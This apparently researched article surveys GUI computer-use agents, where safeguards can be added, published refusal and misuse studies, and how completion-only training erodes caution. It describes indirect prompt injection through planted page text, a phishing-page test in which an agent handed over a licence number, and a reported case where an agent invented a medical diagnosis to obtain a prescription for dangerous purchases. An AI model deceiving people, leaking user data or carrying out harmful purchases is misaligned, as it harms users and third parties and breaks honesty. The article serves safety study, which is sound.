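# Missing safety training and privacy safeguards in GUI agents

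## What is a GUI agent, and where can safeguards be built into it?

A GUI agent is an AI system that carries out a user's task by reading a graphical user interface (the windows, menus, buttons and text boxes on a screen) and clicking, typing and scrolling. Many developers call it a computer-use agent. OpenAI released one, Operator, in January 2025, and Anthropic and Google offer this capability to software developers as a feature of their general models. People use these agents to fill in forms, compare prices, order groceries and make reservations.

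Older automation tools such as Selenium follow a script. A programmer writes down every click, and the script may break when somebody moves a button. A GUI agent needs only a goal and works out the clicks from what appears on the screen. This flexibility creates a privacy risk, because a script enters only the data its author gave it, whereas an agent chooses, page by page, which of the user's details to share. In *Toward a Human-Centered Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy LLM-Powered GUI Agents*, a position paper for a CHI 2025 conference workshop, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) argued that developers often overlook privacy and security safeguards when they train and instruct such agents. To judge that argument, readers need to know what an agent does at each step and who could have changed its behavior.

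### One booking, step by step

Suppose a user types "Find a double room in Lisbon for two nights in June, under €150 a night, and ask me before paying." The request goes first to the scaffold, the software around the model that feeds it screens, carries out its actions and holds its instructions. Google's *Computer use*, a guide for developers, describes the next steps. The scaffold takes a screenshot of the browser and sends it to the model with the request. The model returns a proposed action, such as a click on the destination box, and a short reason for it. The click's location is given as coordinates on a 1,000-by-1,000 grid, which the scaffold converts into pixels. The scaffold then performs the click, takes a new screenshot and sends that to the model.

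Then the cycle repeats. The agent types "Lisbon", opens the calendar, picks the dates, sorts by price, opens a listing and fills in the guest's details, checking the screen again as it goes. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) describes the same loop as perception, reasoning and action, where the reasoning is written out and draws on earlier screenshots as well as the current one. The loop ends when the model signals that the task is finished or that the user is needed. The record of the screens, thoughts and actions is called a trajectory.

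Anthropic's *Computer use tool* explains that the model requests each action, and the developer's own application performs it and returns the result. The application can therefore block an action before it happens. Google's responses can also include a decision from a separate safety system, which classifies the action as allowed, needing the user's confirmation, or blocked.

The payment page is what researchers call a critical point, a moment when the agent should stop and ask for the user's permission. The guest form may be another if it asks for a passport number.

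*Securing Computer-Use Agents*, a survey by Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), models the agent as a policy, π(aₜ | hₜ, oₜ, g, c). At step t the agent picks an action aₜ given its internal state hₜ, built up over earlier steps, its current, partial observation oₜ, the user's goal g and a set of constraints c. In the Lisbon case, g is the room, and c includes the price ceiling and the instruction to ask before paying. Separating g from c is useful because an agent can reach the goal after losing track of the constraints. The survey treats this as a distinct kind of failure, in which the agent is still making progress after dozens of steps but has lost an instruction such as "draft, do not send".

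### Types of agent

Some agents work from screenshots alone. Others read the page's HTML, the code from which the browser draws the page, or the accessibility tree, a structured list of on-screen elements that browsers and operating systems supply to screen readers for blind users. In an example from Anthropic's *Browser use tool*, the agent receives a plain text list of links, text boxes and buttons, each with a label and a reference number. On the hotel site, the list might include a box labelled "Check-in date" and a button labelled "Reserve", and the agent would pick one by its reference number instead of aiming at a spot on the screen.

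This kind of structure is precise, but an agent can use it only where the software exposes it. Screenshots work on anything with a display, provided the model reads them correctly. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the safety document released with the agent, reported that Operator made mistakes with random-looking strings such as Bitcoin wallet addresses. A booking reference is a shorter string of the same sort.

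The choice also changes the risks to the user. A screenshot captures everything on display, including a private message that pops up while the agent compares rooms. Page code can contain text and form fields that don't appear on screen, so the agent may read things that a user watching it can't see. For that reason, Chen and colleagues consider agents that read code or the accessibility tree more vulnerable to content that an attacker has planted in a page. Some newer agents use both kinds of input. Anthropic's *Build production agents with computer use* describes a browser tool that supplies the page's structure alongside the screenshot.

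GUI agents also differ in how developers build them. One way is to train a model end to end, so that its weights handle perception, reasoning, memory and action. *UI-TARS* (2025) called such a system a "native" agent model and noted that training one requires data in which all these parts appear together. The other way is to place a general model that can interpret images in a scaffold. *How do Visual Attributes Influence Web Agents* (2026) compared the two by giving a 7-billion-parameter version of UI-TARS and a general visual model, GLM 4.1v, the same screenshots and instructions.

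Cost is a good reason to specialise. *Fara-7B* (2025) described a small computer-use model trained on fewer than 4,000 hotel tasks and fewer than 4,000 flight tasks. On both, it came within three points of an agent built on o3, then one of OpenAI's strong reasoning models. The o3 agent cost more than ten times as much per task on average.

Specialised and general models differ in where their safeguards come from. A specialised model's behaviour at a payment page depends heavily on what happened there in the example trajectories it was trained on. A general model relies on its maker's training about when to refuse or ask, which is mostly meant for conversation, and the scaffold's developer has to add any other safeguards. By late 2026 the distinction is less clear, because Google's and Anthropic's general models have built-in computer use and some safety training for it.

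### Where a safeguard can enter

A safeguard is anything that lowers the chance of harm. Developers can add one at six stages, some long before the user requests a task and some while the agent is carrying it out.

- Pretraining, when the model learns general patterns from very large amounts of text and images. Developers choose the data, and can leave material out or add examples of careful handling of personal details.
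- Supervised fine-tuning, when the model learns to imitate example trajectories. OpenAI used supervised learning to teach Operator to read screens and click accurately. The same kind of example can show an agent stopping at the payment page.
- Reinforcement learning, when the model tries tasks and training adjusts it towards behaviour that earns a higher score. OpenAI credits this stage with Operator's reasoning and error correction. Whoever writes the score also settles whether a room booked without permission counts as a success.
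- The system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's request. Google publishes a sample that tells the agent to fill in everything and then stop before the last irreversible click. The sample also requires permission for cookie banners and for logging in, so a literal reading would interrupt the Lisbon booking several times.
- The scaffold, which can inspect each screen on the way in and each action on the way out. Details count here. Anthropic's model can request several actions in one response, and Anthropic advises developers who want human approval to check before each action, because a batch can complete a multistep operation in a single turn.
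- Product settings, meaning what the company, the developer or the user has switched on. Operator refused to open certain websites, and on email sites it paused whenever the user stopped watching.

Defaults at this last stage vary between companies. Google's scan for hostile instructions hidden in screenshots is off unless the developer turns it on, and developers can disable some of the rules that trigger a confirmation. Anthropic's equivalent scan runs automatically, and developers have to contact support to turn it off.

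The system prompt, the scaffold and the settings are guardrails, meaning that they sit outside the model's weights. Someone who downloads an open model and writes a new scaffold gets the safeguards trained into the model and none of the guardrails. But developers can change guardrails in an afternoon, without retraining the model. OpenAI built Operator with both kinds of safeguard, reasoning that each layer would reduce the risk left by the others.

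The stage responsible for a failure can't be identified from the screen alone. If the agent pays for the room without asking, its training examples may have gone on to payment without a confirmation step, a developer may have switched off a confirmation rule, or an update may have broken a working check. Chen, Liu and colleagues distinguish where a failure appears from where its cause entered, and assign it to the earliest stage at which somebody introduced the problem or could still have constrained it. Under that rule, some apparent gaps in training will turn out to be gaps in deployment, and vice versa.

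### Three sources of harm

OpenAI sorted Operator's risks by whether the user, the website or the model is "misaligned". All three kinds of risk apply to the hotel booking.

A user may ask the agent to do something harmful, such as booking rooms with a stolen card. Even when the user is honest, content on the screen can manipulate the agent. A listing might contain text telling the agent to send the guest's details elsewhere, which is an indirect prompt injection. Or the site might use a dark pattern, a design that steers visitors into choices against their interest, such as travel insurance that stays in the basket unless the agent removes it. The agent can also make mistakes when nobody intends harm, such as booking the wrong weekend or copying a passport number into an optional box.

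Before adding safeguards, OpenAI ran Operator's model on 100 requests resembling everyday use and found 13 careless errors of this last kind that caused some nuisance. Eight were easy to undo within minutes. The other five were harder to reverse or could have had serious consequences. In one, the model emailed the wrong person, and in another it set a medication reminder for the wrong date. The sample is small, OpenAI chose it, and the model dates from January 2025, so the figure is not an estimate of how often current agents make such errors.

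Other sources group the threats differently. *A Survey on the Safety and Security Threats of Computer-Using Agents* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) separates threats that arise within the agent from threats that outsiders start, and counts both malicious users and malicious websites as outsiders. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Model Card* lists deliberate misuse, unintentional failure and the release of sensitive or harmful information, though either of the first two could cause the third.

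OpenAI's division is the most useful for thinking about training, because a remedy for one source may do nothing for another. For example, training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't address harm that arises during a harmless one, such as booking a room in Lisbon. The boundary between manipulation and carelessness is less clear. Chen, Wu and colleagues cite earlier work in which unrelated content on a harmless page distracted agents from their task, with no attacker involved.

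### When a disclosure is proper

Detecting careless disclosures requires a standard for what an agent may disclose. Most researchers in this area use contextual integrity, the view that whether a flow of information violates privacy depends on the norms of its setting. A list of secret data types would not work, because an agent has to give out a name, a telephone number and a card number to book a room.

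A form field that asks for a driver's licence number is appropriate on a car-hire site, because the firm has to know that the customer may drive, but the same request is inappropriate on a page offering 10% off a hotel room. *Operationalizing Contextual Integrity in Privacy-Conscious Assistants* (Ghalebikesabi, Bagdasaryan and colleagues, 2024) lists the factors to consider: who sends the information, who receives it, whom it concerns, what type it is, on what terms it is shared and for what purpose. An information flow is appropriate if at least one norm of the setting allows it and none forbids it.

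They turned this into two measures for assistants that fill in forms. Utility is the share of fields the assistant fills correctly, out of those that should be filled. Leakage is the share it fills anyway, out of those that should be left empty. An assistant that correctly fills every field on every form gets a perfect utility score and the worst possible leakage score. A test that counts only completed forms would rank it first despite the leakage.

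The norms are harder to determine than the formula suggests. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues asked eight people which of 51 types of information were necessary for 14 kinds of form. They counted a case as settled only if no rater disagreed, and nearly a third remained unsettled. For example, one rater said a US credit card application doesn't need a social security number, and non-citizens can in fact provide other identification. An agent that follows the norms will therefore sometimes have to ask the user.

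### The position paper's claim

Chen and colleagues describe three risks. The first is what they call amplified data leaks. A person chatting with a language model can black out sensitive details, but an agent booking travel needs the real ones. The agent may also visit dozens of sites in minutes, where a person would visit a few, and leave traces on each. The second risk is diminished user control. The user hands over credentials and documents in advance and loses the chance to pause at each page and reconsider. Both risks come from delegation itself and would remain to some degree even with a well-trained agent.

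The remaining risk is insufficient guardrails, a term used broadly here to include training. The paper states that protections for privacy and security "are often overlooked in the training and prompting of GUI agents", and that this leaves the agents vulnerable to attack. These are separate claims, one about what developers do and one about the consequences, and evidence for one doesn't necessarily support the other. "Often" also allows for exceptions, and the same paper describes Operator's confirmations, its supervised mode for sensitive sites and its detection of threats after the fact. *Towards Trustworthy GUI Agents* (Shi, Yu and colleagues, 2025) made a similar criticism of research the same year, saying that studies concentrated on task completion and often neglected security.

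Chen and colleagues built a phishing website, a fraudulent page designed to collect personal data, and had a user ask Anthropic's then-current computer-use agent to get a discount there. When the page requested a driver's licence number, the agent entered a fictitious one it had been given, without recognising the fraud or questioning why a discount should require a licence. This was a clear failure by the standard of contextual integrity, and it involved both a malicious page and a careless agent.

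The example illustrates the claim but does not show how common the failure is. It involves one agent from early 2025 on one site the researchers built, and the paper gives no count of how often that agent, or any other, would have stopped. The example also does not establish that the safeguard had to come from training, since a rule in the system prompt or a confirmation step in the scaffold might have caught the same disclosure.

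## How much safety training do GUI agents receive today?

Developers rarely publish how much safety training their GUI agents receive. A technical report may give the exact number of example trajectories but not how many end with the agent declining a request or asking for permission. Testing Chen and colleagues' claim of neglect therefore requires indirect evidence: what developers disclose about safety, how often their agents refuse harmful requests, and what their reports list as training data.

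### What developers disclose

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues) records 45 pieces of information about each of 30 widely used agents, as of 31 December 2025. The sample is not limited to GUI agents. Twelve of the agents are chat applications with tools, thirteen are workflow products for businesses, and five work mainly in a browser or directly on a device.

The AI Agent Index found no published internal safety testing results for 25 of its 30 agents, and no information about third-party testing for 23. Of the 13 most autonomous agents, only four came with a safety evaluation of the agent itself. The Index's *Further Details* page lists these as ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Codex and Claude Code are coding tools, and Claude Code works through a text terminal, so only ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use are clearly GUI agents.

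Developers disclosed much less about safety than about other subjects. In the eight fields on safety, 56% of the entries had no public information behind them, compared with about 15% across all 45 fields. The University of Cambridge's press release *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that safety information was missing for 64% of entries for browser agents, 63% for business agents and 43% for chat agents. Browser agents, the closest match to the GUI agents discussed here, also run with the least supervision.

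A company that tests its agent thoroughly but keeps the results private looks the same in the Index as one that has never tested its agent, because the team used only public documents and ran no tests of its own. The team wrote "None found" where it found no information and "None" only where it could confirm that something was absent. It gave the companies four weeks to correct their entries, but only 23% had replied by publication, and only four of the 30 with substantive comments.

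The Index is even weaker evidence about training, because none of its eight safety fields records whether the developer trained the model to refuse or stop. The fields cover guardrails, sandboxing (running the agent in an isolated environment), risk evaluation, safety evaluation, third-party testing, benchmarks, rewards for reporting bugs, and known incidents.

The team also left out features of the underlying model. Nearly all of the agents run on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, whose makers train them to refuse many harmful requests, so a browser company that builds on one of these models gets that training without doing any itself. Staufer argues in the Cambridge release that behaviour critical to safety comes from the agent's planning, tools, memory and policies as well as from the model. If so, training a model for conversation may not be enough once it operates a screen, and researchers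 can check this by testing how agents behave.

### Microsoft's refusal tests

*Fara-7B*, the November 2025 report on Microsoft's small computer-use model, reports how often several models refused harmful tasks in two tests. The first, AgentHarm-Chat, draws on an existing benchmark of harmful requests to AI agents. The Fara-7B team wrote the second, WebTailBench-Refusals, by hand. It has 111 tasks that an agent could plausibly carry out on the web, in seven categories including illegal activities, harassment and misinformation.

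| Model | AgentHarm-Chat: refused | WebTailBench-Refusals: refused |
|---|---|---|
| Fara-7B (Microsoft) | 94.2% | 81.9% |
| computer-use-preview (OpenAI) | 84.6% | 69.3% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B (ByteDance) | 3.8% | 5.4% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking (general model in a scaffold) | 3.8% | 17.1% |

The most informative comparison in the table is between Fara-7B and UI-TARS-1.5-7B. Both developers started from the same open model, Qwen2.5-VL, so the 90-point difference on AgentHarm-Chat must come largely from what each did next. Fara-7B also completed more tasks on WebVoyager, a benchmark of ordinary web tasks (73.5% versus 66.4% for UI-TARS), so it did not get its AgentHarm-Chat score by refusing everything.

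Microsoft ran this comparison on its own model, chose the competitors and wrote one of the two tests. It had also trained Fara-7B on tasks similar to those in WebTailBench-Refusals, and acknowledged that this might give the model an advantage on that test. That advantage can't account for the gap with UI-TARS, because the gap is even wider on AgentHarm-Chat. Fara-7B leads OpenAI's model by about 10 to 13 points, and an independent test might shrink or reverse that lead.

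The team left out agents built on general models such as GPT-5, explaining that these agents refused less often and that their results could vary with the content filters on the developer's account. Such filters make it harder to infer training from refusals, because when a company hosts the model, a refusal may come from the weights or from a filter in front of them. A downloaded model such as UI-TARS-1.5-7B has no hosted filter to confuse the result.

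All of these models date from 2025. In June 2026, *Fara-1.5* (Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reported that three successors to Fara-7B refused all 111 tasks. But some of the refusal examples used to train the new models were reworded versions of those same tasks, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how the models would handle a kind of harm they hadn't been trained to refuse.

### Misuse on real phones

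An outside team has since tested some of the same developers' models under more realistic conditions. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients*, studied agents that operate a phone through its screen. They extracted 144 misuse tasks from six laws and regulations and 34 official or media sources describing violations. They then combined these tasks with the functions of 27 commercial apps to produce 1,381 specific requests, all in plain language and without tricks to get around a model's refusals.

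They then ran three tests. In the first, the agent saw the phone's home screen and one of the 1,381 requests, and the researchers recorded whether it refused immediately. In the second, which covered 144 tasks, they showed the agent screenshots from a recording of a person doing the task, one step at a time, and checked whether it chose the same action as the person. In the third, five agents attempted 50 tasks on a physical phone. A reviewer had to approve each action and blocked the last harmful one, such as the tap that would have sent an abusive message, but still counted the task as completed.

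| Model | Refused at first step (1,381 requests) | Refused during replay (144 tasks) | Refused on phone (50 tasks) | Completed on phone (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-medium | 37.9% | 38.2% | 76% | 6% |
| Claude-Sonnet-4.5 | 21.9% | 15.3% | not run | not run |
| Seed-2.0-Pro | 7.5% | 8.3% | 20% | 78% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 4.4% | 4.9% | 14% | 86% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 2.2% | 2.8% | not run | not run |
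| AutoGLM-Phone | 0% | 0% | 0% | 96% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 78% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 0% | 0% | not run | not run |

AutoGLM-Phone, GUI-Owl-1.5-8B and UI-TARS-1.5-7B, three open models that their developers specialised for operating screens, refused nothing. The result for UI-TARS-1.5-7B is close to the figures of 3.8% and 5.4% that Microsoft obtained independently with different tasks. This agreement makes the finding much harder to dismiss than if it rested only on Microsoft's comparison with its rivals.

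The commercial models varied widely in how often they refused. On the phone, GPT-5.4-medium refused 38 of the 50 tasks and completed three, while Gemini-3.1-Pro refused seven and completed the other 43. Every commercial model given both tests refused more often on the phone than at the first step, because an agent may begin a task and refuse partway through. A test that records only the first response can therefore make an agent look more compliant than it is.

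Most of the commercial models refused openly hostile requests more often than requests that looked routine. Gemini-3.1-Pro refused 7.2% of harassment requests at the first step and 1.4% of fraud requests, where the harmful action may be only posting a comment or sending contact details. GPT-5.4-medium also refused harassment most often, at 51.3%, but still refused 41.7% of fraud requests.

Some of these low figures reflect how Sun and colleagues defined misuse. They counted a task as misuse if its outcome would break one of the regulations they chose. About 12% of the original 144 tasks fall in the social polarization category, which includes flaunting wealth and advocating against marriage. A developer in another jurisdiction might see no reason to train a model to refuse those tasks. But the definition can't explain the open models' zero refusal rates, because those models also refused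 no tasks involving harassment, fraud or illegal purchases.

In a few separate trials with more dangerous requests, the researchers asked Claude-Opus-4.8, GPT-5.4-medium and Gemini-3.1-Pro to buy combinations of products that could produce toxic substances or explosions. None refused at any step, and all three pressed the buttons to pay. When one product required a prescription, Claude-Opus-4.8 made up a diagnosis without being asked to, obtained the prescription from an online doctor and completed the order. These individual cases are too few to establish a failure rate, but even GPT-5.4-medium, the most cautious model in the main tests, failed.

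The researchers also asked six of the models to judge whether the 144 tasks were harmful instead of carrying them out. GUI-Owl-1.5-8B classified 68.8% of them as harmful, UI-TARS-1.5-7B 64.6% and AutoGLM-Phone 60.4%, and none of the three misjudged any of the 144 harmless control tasks. The models could often identify the harm, but this had no effect on what they did when asked to perform the same tasks. Qwen3.5-Plus had the widest gap, identifying 93.1% of the harmful tasks but refusing 2.2% of requests at the first step.

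This supports Staufer's point about agents and their underlying models. The three specialised models had evidently kept some knowledge of what is harmful but did not usually act on it while operating a phone. Sun and colleagues suggest that later training on screen tasks may have weakened the original safety training, or that safety training in a question-and-answer format may not fully carry over to actions.

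### What open-model reports list as training data

Test results can't reveal whether a developer tried to train caution and failed or never tried. For open models, technical reports give some indication.

ByteDance's *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) covers the successor to the model that refused almost nothing. Its training included tutorials collected from the internet, recordings of people thinking aloud as they work, corrections made by annotators while the agent runs, and reinforcement learning on tasks from 690 websites. Rewards depend mainly on whether the final outcome is correct. The main text doesn't describe any refusal examples, training to ask permission or safety tests. When choosing websites for general web tasks, the developers removed services that require a login. This is a sensible precaution during training, but accounts hold much of a user's private information, so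 the model had fewer chances to practise handling it.

UI-TARS-2 may still have some safety training. ByteDance built it from an earlier general model, Seed-thinking-1.6, and reused all of that model's post-training data, which could include refusals. Neither Microsoft nor Sun and colleagues tested UI-TARS-2, so its refusal rate may differ from its predecessor's.

*OpenCUA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a family of open models trained to imitate people, using 22,625 demonstrations collected from people working on their own computers. The annotators signed consent forms, and the team used several layers of protection for their data. These measures protect the annotators rather than teach the agent to protect its future users. Reviewers graded the demonstrations on clarity of goal, diversity and complexity, and none of these criteria gives credit for pausing before a payment.

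OpenCUA can click, type, scroll, wait, or end the task by declaring success or failure. It has no action for asking the user a question. Fara-7B had none either, and Microsoft trained it to end the task when it needed permission, so a model without such an action can still be cautious. But an agent that can only continue or quit is poorly suited to a booking that needs just one approval from the user. Microsoft added an action for asking the user in Fara-1.5.

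The evidence is thinner for two other leading open models. *EvoCUA* (2026) reports a success rate of 56.7% on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, and names more reinforcement learning and "fully autonomous computer use capabilities" as the next goals. These goals concern capability and don't show whether the training data included refusals. For GUI-Owl-1.5, the best evidence is its behaviour in the phone study, where it refused none of 1,381 requests. According to Sun and colleagues, its developers made the 8-billion-parameter version by fine-tuning Qwen3-VL-8B, a general model, on interface tasks. The lack of refusals suggests that they added little refusal training for such tasks, or that the training they added didn't work.

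*Fara-1.5* is the exception, because Microsoft published the proportions of its training data. Instruction following and safety together make up about 0.1% of the examples (2,000 to 4,000 out of nearly two million), while dragging objects across the screen makes up 0.8%.

That 0.1% understates Microsoft's effort. Awadallah and colleagues also checked the ordinary task trajectories for behaviour at critical points, and discarded any in which the agent took an irreversible step without approval. The model therefore also learns some caution from the remaining shopping and booking examples, which the developers count as web tasks. The share of data labelled "safety" is a poor measure of how much safety training a model has received. But such a small share does suggest that developers can add explicit refusal examples without using much of the training budget, which makes cost a weaker excuse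 for their apparent absence elsewhere.

### OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose models underlie most commercial agents, also disclose the most. The AI Agent Index found safety evaluations for four highly autonomous agents, all made by these three companies. The evaluations appear in the agents' system cards.

OpenAI's card for Operator has influenced other developers. Both Fara reports organise their safety work around its division of risks. Anthropic's entry among the four is for Claude Code, so at the end of 2025 the Index listed no Anthropic card for an agent that mainly operates a screen. But Anthropic has offered computer use through its general models since 2024, and the Index did not cover those models' own features.

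A system card can show that a company looked for a risk, but comparing the companies' training would require something like Microsoft's breakdown of its data. Cards also go out of date quickly. Google's covers Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, but Gemini-3.1-Pro, a later general model, completed 43 of the 50 phone tasks. A developer could not have inferred from good results for the first model how the second behaves on a phone.

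The companies differ more clearly in the phone study than in their own documents. OpenAI's model refused about three-quarters of the tasks on the phone, and Google's refused about one in seven. Anthropic's Claude-Sonnet-4.5, a 2025 model, fell between them in the two cheaper tests and was not tested in the 50-task trial. These figures are for models available by June 2026, run in the researchers' own scaffold. A company's finished product may add confirmations and filters that this setup lacked.

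### Where the claim of neglect holds

Chen and colleagues' claim fits specialised open models best. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, GUI-Owl-1.5-8B and AutoGLM-Phone behaved as if they had never been trained to refuse a GUI task, and the main text of the UI-TARS-2 paper focuses on completing tasks. Safety training also matters most for these models, because anyone who downloads them can remove the guardrails around them.

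Fara-7B is also open and has only 7 billion parameters, but it refused most of the harmful tasks in Microsoft's tests, so openness and small size aren't the cause. Chen and colleagues' claim is wrong about Microsoft, and it was already wrong about OpenAI when they made it, since Operator had both trained and external safeguards from the start. "Overlooked" is too strong for Google and Anthropic, because their models refuse some harmful tasks on a phone. However, the phone study suggests that their safety training is unreliable, especially when a harmful task consists of ordinary-looking steps.

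Almost all of this evidence concerns users who ask for something harmful, but Chen and colleagues were at least as worried about honest users whose data leaks. Refusal rates don't measure whether an agent will copy a passport number into an optional form field. The closest evidence is on whether agents stop at critical points. Fara-7B stopped in time in 19 of 23 test tasks, again in Microsoft's own evaluation.

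*Fara-1.5* has the best-documented safety training of the open models discussed here, but that training covers only part of the privacy problem. It teaches the agent to fill in personal details that the user has supplied, ask for any required details that are missing, and submit the form only with the user's approval. The published rules don't tell the agent to check whether there is a good reason for the form to request these details. On a fraudulent discount page that demands a driver's licence number, an agent following these rules would enter the number if the user had supplied it, then ask before submitting the form unless the user had already given permission.

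## Why does training for task completion leave out caution?

In their basic form, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning score a GUI agent on what it achieved and ignore any harm it did along the way. The agent may still be cautious, but it must have learned that from earlier training or from tasks where caution also helped it finish.

### The two training objectives

For supervised fine-tuning, the developer gathers a set D of examples from successful trajectories. Each example pairs a context c (the user's request, recent screenshots and earlier actions) with the recorded response y, such as a click on "Reserve". Training adjusts the model's weights, θ, to make this loss as small as possible:

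L(θ) = − average of log π_θ(y | c) over all pairs (c, y) in D

Here π_θ(y | c) is the probability the model gives the recorded response, so the loss falls as the model copies the recordings more closely. Suppose two people book the same room, and one fills in an optional passport field while the other leaves it empty. Both trajectories end in a booking, so both enter D, and the model learns to imitate both.

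The training formula has no term for harm, so harm can affect the result only through the choice of examples. Awadallah and colleagues, for example, included safety data in Fara-1.5's training mixture and trained the model to halt at critical points. Developers who train only on successful trajectories, regardless of what happened along the way, don't teach the model this caution.

For reinforcement learning, Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, give an objective for search agents that also fits GUI agents. In simplified form, training maximises

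J(θ) = E[r(τ)] − β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

The first part of the training objective is the average reward r over the agent's trajectories τ. If the reward depends only on completion, r(τ) = e(s_T), where s_T is the final state of the computer and e is a program that checks whether the task is done. The second part, which some developers leave out, penalises the model for drifting from an earlier version of itself, π_ref. This can preserve the earlier version's refusals, but it penalises drift towards caution as much as drift away from it, so it doesn't measure harm either.

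*Qwen-CUA* (Qwen Team and Xlang Lab, 2026) describes a large screenshot-based agent trained with a reward of this kind. A program checks only the final state, and everything the model generated during the attempt receives the same credit. If such an agent filled in the passport box while making a correct booking, training would reinforce that action along with the useful ones.

Training that rewards only task completion can reward some careful behaviour. Qwen-CUA's training includes tasks in which a simulated user has information the agent lacks, so an agent that asks for it is more likely to reach the right result. But an agent that asks for permission and gets it receives the same reward as one that never asked, because the final state is the same.

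### What recordings leave out

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, traced unsafe behaviour to gaps in both stages. Agents learn from human trajectories that record actions but not the reasons for them. A person may hesitate over an oddly worded option or scroll down to check the fine print, but developers almost never log these small decisions, so the agent learns to click through without learning why a safer path might be better. The researchers also argued that training objectives reward progress towards completion and rarely penalise unsafe shortcuts.

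The researchers based this explanation on a test of six agents on deceptive websites. Two of the agents noticed a pre-ticked data-sharing box and left it ticked. That behaviour fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the researchers did not examine the agents' training data or rewards.

In *Qwen-CUA*, annotators did not write down detailed reasons at each step, so the developers had a model reconstruct them from the screen, the earlier steps and the action the person took. They then removed reconstructions that didn't match what the person did. This method can produce a sensible reason for every click, but it has no access to the doubts the person considered and dismissed. Recording people as they think aloud, as ByteDance did for UI-TARS-2, could capture some of those doubts.

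The problem also comes from other models, which now produce many of the training examples. *Beyond Task Completion* (Kang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,199 successful trajectories from Qwen3.7-Plus. In the paper's safety test, that model avoided the harmful outcome only 5% of the time. A smaller model trained to imitate its successes therefore has few examples of caution to learn from.

### How large must a penalty be?

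The obvious repair is to subtract something for harm:

reward = completion − λ × leak

Completion is 1 if the agent finishes the task and 0 if it doesn't, leak is 1 if it discloses data it should have kept private, and λ sets the price of a leak. Take two imaginary agents. A hasty one completes 90% of its tasks and leaks data in 30%, while a careful one completes 80% and leaks in 2%. Their average rewards are:

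- hasty: 0.90 − 0.30λ
- careful: 0.80 − 0.02λ

With no penalty, the hasty agent scores 0.90 and the careful agent scores 0.80. The careful agent scores higher once 0.28λ exceeds 0.10, or when λ is above about 0.36. The developer therefore has to penalize a leak by more than about a third of the value of a completed task. At λ = 1, the careful agent scores 0.78 and the hasty agent 0.60.

The threshold depends on how often leaks happen. If the hasty agent leaked in 3% of tasks and the careful one in 0.2%, with the same completion rates, λ would have to exceed about 3.6. Rare harms need a larger penalty, and developers may find them harder to notice.

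Kang and colleagues avoid having to choose λ by defining the reward as completion multiplied by a safety score, which drops to zero as soon as the agent triggers a forbidden event. Under this reward, the hasty agent would get between 0.60 and 0.70, depending on how many of its leaks occurred in tasks it completed, and the careful one would get between 0.78 and 0.80. However, forbidden events are hard to detect. The researchers' program checks the screen state after every step, because an agent can do something harmful and then restore the screen, which a check of the final state would miss. The program also looks for hazards that the researchers planted, whereas an ordinary website has no list of forbidden events.

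### Why a larger penalty can fail

The arithmetic above compares average rewards, but some training algorithms rescale rewards before using them. The widely used GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) has the model attempt the same task several times. Its standard form subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that attempt.

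Suppose eight attempts all complete the task and one of them leaks. The seven clean attempts each receive a reward of 1, and the leaking one receives 1 − λ, where λ is the penalty for leaking. The leaking attempt's reward differs from the average by −7λ/8, and the standard deviation is √7 · λ/8. Dividing the first by the second cancels λ, so the attempt's advantage is −√7, or about −2.6, for any positive penalty.

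Rescaling also magnifies small reductions in reward. Suppose none of the eight attempts leaks, but four of them include a check that lowers the reward from 1 to 0.95. Those four get an advantage of −1, the same as if the check had halved the reward. When harm is rare, most groups look like this one, and each pushes the model to stop checking.

*TAP* (Dong, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in agents that use software tools instead of a screen. The researchers built 1,295 tasks in which every request was harmless but a hidden hazard was present in about 12% of episodes. They then trained three small open models with GRPO. Before training, the models caused harm in 79% to 92% of the hazardous episodes. Afterwards, all three caused harm in at least 99%. When the researchers multiplied the negative rewards by eight, the models still caused harm in 94% to 96% of these episodes, which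 was worse than before training.

Their alternative, TAP, gives much more weight to the worst attempts in each group. Agents trained with it were safer than the untrained models in every case, but they still caused harm in 57% to 82% of hazardous episodes. Their task completion was up to about five points lower than with GRPO.

Whether larger penalties fail depends on the algorithm. *Qwen-CUA* divides by the standard deviation, so its method has the same weakness. Kang and colleagues subtract the average but don't divide, so a larger λ would have more effect in their version.

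Other experiments had better results with penalties. In *RLVP* (2026), agents trained only on outcomes broke rules in nearly every episode when those rules had no effect on the outcome. A penalty for breaking them brought violations close to zero, and task success stayed high. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) compared three versions of a model on tasks with restricted permissions. The original model completed the task safely in 72.9% of attempts, the version trained only on the task in 25.0%, and the version trained with a penalty for violations in 91.7%. All three reached the minimum goal every time, so measuring completion alone would not have shown the difference.

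The results probably differ partly because the penalty applied more often in *RLVP*. Its outcome-trained agents broke the rules almost constantly, so most groups of attempts contained violations to learn from, while Dong and colleagues studied hazards that seldom appeared. Privacy failures can be frequent or rare. An agent that fills in optional boxes would trigger a penalty on many forms, but a fraudulent page that asks for a driver's licence number may hardly ever appear in training.

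### Fine-tuning on harmless web tasks

Training only for task completion might fail to add caution, or it might also remove caution the model already had. Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) tested the second possibility in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*. They took three open models that already had safety training from their developers and fine-tuned them on ordinary web-navigation trajectories with no harmful examples.

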